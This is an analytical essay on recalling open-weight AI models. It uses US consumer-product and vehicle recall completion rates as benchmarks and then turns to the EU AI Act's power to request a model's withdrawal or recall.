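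Such a takedown should also have a review date. If a comparable model appears six months later and hosts leave it online, keeping the first one offline no longer prevents much misuse but still stops researchers from checking results that depend on it.

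## Product recall completion rates as a benchmark

A takedown almost always misses some copies of a model, just as a recall of heaters or cars misses some units. American regulators publish figures on how many dangerous products their recalls reach, and the share is tiny for household goods that people have already bought. These figures are a fairer standard for model withdrawals than the removal of every copy. The comparison is imperfect because people can duplicate a model, unlike a heater, and some may keep it for the same capability that made it dangerous.

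### How a recall works

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees recalls of household goods such as hair dryers and cribs. It can order a recall, but its staff nearly always negotiate a plan with the company instead. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop* (2018), the transcript of a July 2017 meeting, describes what such a plan usually contains.

The company stops selling the product and alerts distributors, retailers and any customers it can identify. Retailers set their stock aside and block its sale at the till. The company explains the hazard to the public and offers customers a refund, a repair or a comparable replacement at no cost. It also redesigns or discontinues the product, and sends the agency monthly reports on how many units it has dealt with.

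By this standard, Microsoft's withdrawal of Mage-Flow was only the first step of a recall. Microsoft stopped offering the weights, but it doesn't seem to have given a reason, contacted the people who had downloaded them or offered a replacement. A company already using the model couldn't tell whether it needed to stop.

### Why 65% and 6% can both be right

The completion rate, which CPSC calls the correction rate, is a simple fraction:

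completion rate = units refunded, repaired or replaced ÷ units covered by the recall

The agency's staff calculated the recall completion rate for 865 closed cases from fiscal years 2013 to 2016. The rate was about 65% overall, but about 6% for products that consumers already had. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives the same overall rate and number of cases, but dates the cases from 2014.

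The two figures are compatible because a recall covers unsold stock as well as goods in people's homes. Suppose a company recalls 100,000 heaters. It corrects every heater that is still in a warehouse or shop, and 6% of those it has sold. If s is the unsold share, an overall rate of 65% requires:

s + 0.06 × (1 − s) = 0.65

s = 0.59 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 0.63

So about 63,000 heaters had never reached a customer. Customers had the other 37,000, and about 35,000 of those are still in use, stored in a cupboard, or in a landfill. This is only an illustration, since the published figures combine hundreds of recalls. Companies also fail to correct some unsold stock, because thieves take it or the retailer loses track of it. If the company corrected only 90% of its unsold heaters, s would have to be about 70%.

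The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how early the company acts. If most of the goods are still in warehouses, the company can achieve a high rate without persuading many customers to do anything.

The 6% figure is also imprecise. It counts a crib that somebody threw away as uncorrected, although the crib can no longer hurt anyone. It also counts a product as corrected if the customer asked for a repair kit, even if they never installed it. Kids In Danger's *Two Days at CPSC Talking About Recall Effectiveness and Agency Priorities* (2017), a report by a child-safety group that attended the workshop, points out that recalls with poor results tend to stay open longer. Since the staff counted only closed cases, the true average was probably below 6%.

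GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warns that CPSC may not be able to judge recalls accurately with this single measure. It also found that, for recalls that closed between February 2016 and May 2020, only 61% of companies had submitted the underlying monthly reports more than three quarters of the time.

### Why newer cars do better

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls of road vehicles, and its figures are more recent. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers 3,297 recalls that manufacturers issued between 2010 and 2022. Its formula removes vehicles that no longer need a repair or that nobody can bring in:

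completion rate = vehicles repaired, or inspected and found not to need it ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

The numerator of the completion rate also includes vehicles returned to a manufacturer's inventory. NHTSA generally takes the rate from the fifth quarterly report after the repair becomes available, and gives larger recalls more weight. By that report, major manufacturers had repaired about 61% of the vehicles they recalled over the whole period.

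| What the regulator counted | Recalls from | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods, including unsold stock | Fiscal years 2013–2016 | About 65% |
| Consumer goods already with consumers | Fiscal years 2013–2016 | About 6% |
| Vehicles, oldest in the recall 0–3 years old | 2018–2022 | 84.1% |
| Vehicles, oldest in the recall 4–9 years old | 2018–2022 | 62.6% |
| Vehicles, oldest in the recall 10 or more years old | 2018–2022 | 34.2% |

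The age groups are approximate. Manufacturers don't tell NHTSA how many vehicles of each model year they have repaired, so the agency classifies a recall by its oldest vehicle.

Part of the gap between cars and consumer goods comes from the formulas, since NHTSA subtracts scrapped cars and CPSC doesn't subtract discarded products. But owners also behave differently. Car manufacturers must write to owners by first-class mail, and a free car repair is worth the owner's time. Price seems to matter within CPSC's figures too. Consumers responded for 4% of products that cost less than $20, but for about 32% of those that cost $10,000 or more.

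NHTSA suggests that newer cars have higher recall completion rates because their owners still take them to the manufacturer's dealers, who have the original buyer's contact details. As a car ages, it changes hands and the dealers lose track of it.

### Hub pages as shops, disks as homes

In a recall of an open-weight model, the official download page, the mirrors on other hub pages and the services that run the model for customers would correspond to unsold stock. The companies in charge of them can stop distribution, much as a shop can block an item at the till. A copy on somebody's own disk would correspond to a heater at home, which nobody can correct unless its owner cooperates.

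The comparison runs into trouble when somebody tries to count. A warehouse holds a certain number of heaters, but a download page can supply any number of copies. Deleting the page might prevent ten downloads or a million. There is no model equivalent of the 63,000 unsold heaters, and so no equivalent of the 65%. The 6% does have an equivalent:

completion rate among holders = holders who deleted, repaired or replaced their copy ÷ holders when the recall began

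Nobody has these numbers for any withdrawal in this field. The retained share of downloads can't be used to work them out because it counts only new copies.

Even if 6% of holders deleted a model, the progress would be less lasting than in a heater recall with the same completion rate. Suppose a company gets back 9,900 of the 10,000 heaters it has sold. A hundred dangerous heaters remain, and that number can only fall, so the recall has made lasting progress without being complete. If 9,900 of 10,000 holders delete a model, any one of the other hundred can upload it again, and 10,000 people might have it next month.

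### Holders who want the dangerous feature

Many product recalls fail because people don't know about them. Kids In Danger exists because a child, Danny Keysar, died in a recalled portable crib. Presumably nobody who knew about the danger would have used it. In such cases, each additional person who sees a recall notice is likely to act on it.

A recall of VibeVoice would have been different because someone who clones voices for fraud has no reason to worry about their own safety. The model harms the person who answers the phone. The fraudster could understand the notice and still keep the model, and the notice might even prompt them to make a backup. The completion rate could therefore be quite high while the harm hardly changed.

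Recall data suggest that danger alone doesn't make people act, even when they are the ones at risk. CPSC found lower completion rates for products its staff considered more hazardous than for those with little or no hazard. In three of the cases it analysed, people died after the company had announced the recall. The agency didn't explain the difference in completion rates, so the finding doesn't show that serious warnings put people off. But a developer shouldn't assume that people will respond to a notice just because it is alarming.

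The comparison works much better for a flaw that hurts the user. Suppose a hospital uses an open-weight model to write up doctors' dictation, and the developer finds that the model sometimes gets doses wrong. The hospital wants accurate notes, can probably find where it installed the model, and could face a lawsuit if it ignored a warning. It would cooperate with a recall at least as readily as the owner of a new car. The same goes for a software company that learns its coding model inserts a security hole, or for anyone who downloaded the fake OpenAI repository with data-stealing software in it.

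These users probably outnumber the malicious ones for most general models, so a recall could be worth running even if it had no effect on criminals. But the developer would need to be clear about the recall's purpose. A recall that gets a faulty model out of hospitals has succeeded even if hobbyists keep their copies, while one meant to prevent voice fraud could reach the same completion rate without preventing any.

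### Notice, registration and a better replacement

Correction rates in CPSC's data vary most with how companies notified customers. When a company could contact all or nearly all its customers directly, by email, letter or phone, about 50% of the products with consumers were corrected. When it relied on a press release, the rate was 6%. The data aren't experimental, and companies that know their customers may also sell more expensive products to more attentive people. Still, the gap is wide enough that direct contact probably explains a good part of it.

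Two recalls of personal emergency transmitters fit this explanation. Each covered roughly 200,000 devices, all already with consumers. Both had very high completion rates, which the agency's staff attributed to direct contact and to the seriousness of the fault, which could stop the device from working when its owner needed to call for help.

To contact customers directly, a company needs to know who they are. According to Williams, workshop participants suggested that shops could offer registration at the till, or companies could use QR codes and rewards. An access gate already registers a model's users, but it misses anyone who downloads it from a mirror, just as a car dealer misses the second and third owners of an old car.

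A public lookup tool could help some of these people. Drivers can enter their car's identification number on NHTSA's website to see whether it needs a repair, even if they bought it second-hand and never received a letter. Similarly, a hub could publish the digital fingerprints of faulty model files, and the software that loads models could check the list and show a warning. This would reach holders the developer doesn't know about, if they go online occasionally. It would miss compressed and converted copies unless somebody added their fingerprints too, and users could ignore the warning or switch it off.

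A notice is most useful if a fix is ready. Completion rates were about 67% when car owners heard within 60 days that a repair was available, and about 45% when that took a year or more. NHTSA suspects that owners who have to wait get frustrated or lose interest. Between 2010 and 2022, Mercedes-Benz had a completion rate of only 12.2% for recalls of Takata's defective air bags, where parts were scarce and many of the cars were old, compared with 70.2% for its other recalls.

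The equivalent of a repair for a model is a corrected version that does the same job. CPSC's staff insist that a replacement have equivalent features to the original, because otherwise customers won't want to swap. They also found that consumers responded better when they had a choice of remedies. A developer could follow this advice by publishing the corrected weights on the day it withdraws the old ones, in the usual compressed formats and under the same licence. A company that has fine-tuned the old model on its own data would still have to repeat that work and test the result, so it might also want a smaller patch or instructions for a temporary workaround. The developer could not offer a refund, the easiest remedy for most consumers, because the model was free.

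Meta achieved something like this, perhaps by accident, when Llama 2 replaced the leaked LLaMA. VibeVoice-Realtime restricted the voices available, so it was a poorer replacement for anyone who wanted to clone a voice. When users want the same capability that makes a model unsafe, the developer can't offer a replacement that is both safe and equivalent. At best, it can improve everything else enough that ordinary users switch, leaving fewer people with a reason to maintain the old version and make it easy to run.

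### The EU's power to request a recall

American product regulators have no obvious counterpart for AI models, but the European Union has created one in law. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model that poses systemic risk (a large-scale risk from the most capable models) offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

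The Act calls this a request, but a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit is €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million.

These enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026. According to a European Commission Q&A, the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and may use its formal powers if those aren't enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes that a regulation setting out the procedure for evaluating models and imposing fines followed on 10 August.

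A developer isn't exempt from these rules just because it gives the weights away. The definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* include models that a company supplies free of charge in the course of a commercial activity. But the power covers only general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It would not cover an adapter that draws one actress, and it might not cover a model that only reads scripts aloud.

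A provider of open weights could comply with the first two measures fairly easily. To restrict availability, it could gate its official page or block downloads from the EU. To withdraw the model, it could delete the page, stop offering the model through its own service and ask hubs to remove mirrors. If it had contracts with the companies that host the model, as Moonshot does for K3, it might be able to make them stop. It couldn't force the owner of a mirror to remove the model if the licence allowed redistribution, and Article 93 gives the Commission no power over the owner unless they are also a provider.

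It is less clear what a recall would require, because the Act defines the term only for AI systems, meaning roughly a model together with the software that makes it usable. It counts as a recall any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. If the Commission read the word the same way for models, a provider would have to make a serious attempt but would not have to succeed with every copy. It could write to registered users asking them to delete their copies, publish a corrected version and add the old files to a public warning list. A fine would then be hard to justify, since the provider would have been neither defiant nor negligent.

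The same definition refers to systems made available to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A model recall based on this definition would cover copies held by companies and public bodies, but not those held by hobbyists at home. That is a large gap if the aim is to stop misuse, but the holders it does cover are roughly the ones who would respond to a recall notice anyway.

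A developer that kept no record of its users could say it had nobody to contact, and so do less than one that had required users to register before downloading. If a provider of one of the most capable models offered, during the structured dialogue, to register the companies that download its weights, the Commission could address this by making that commitment binding before the next release, in time to collect the companies' contact details.
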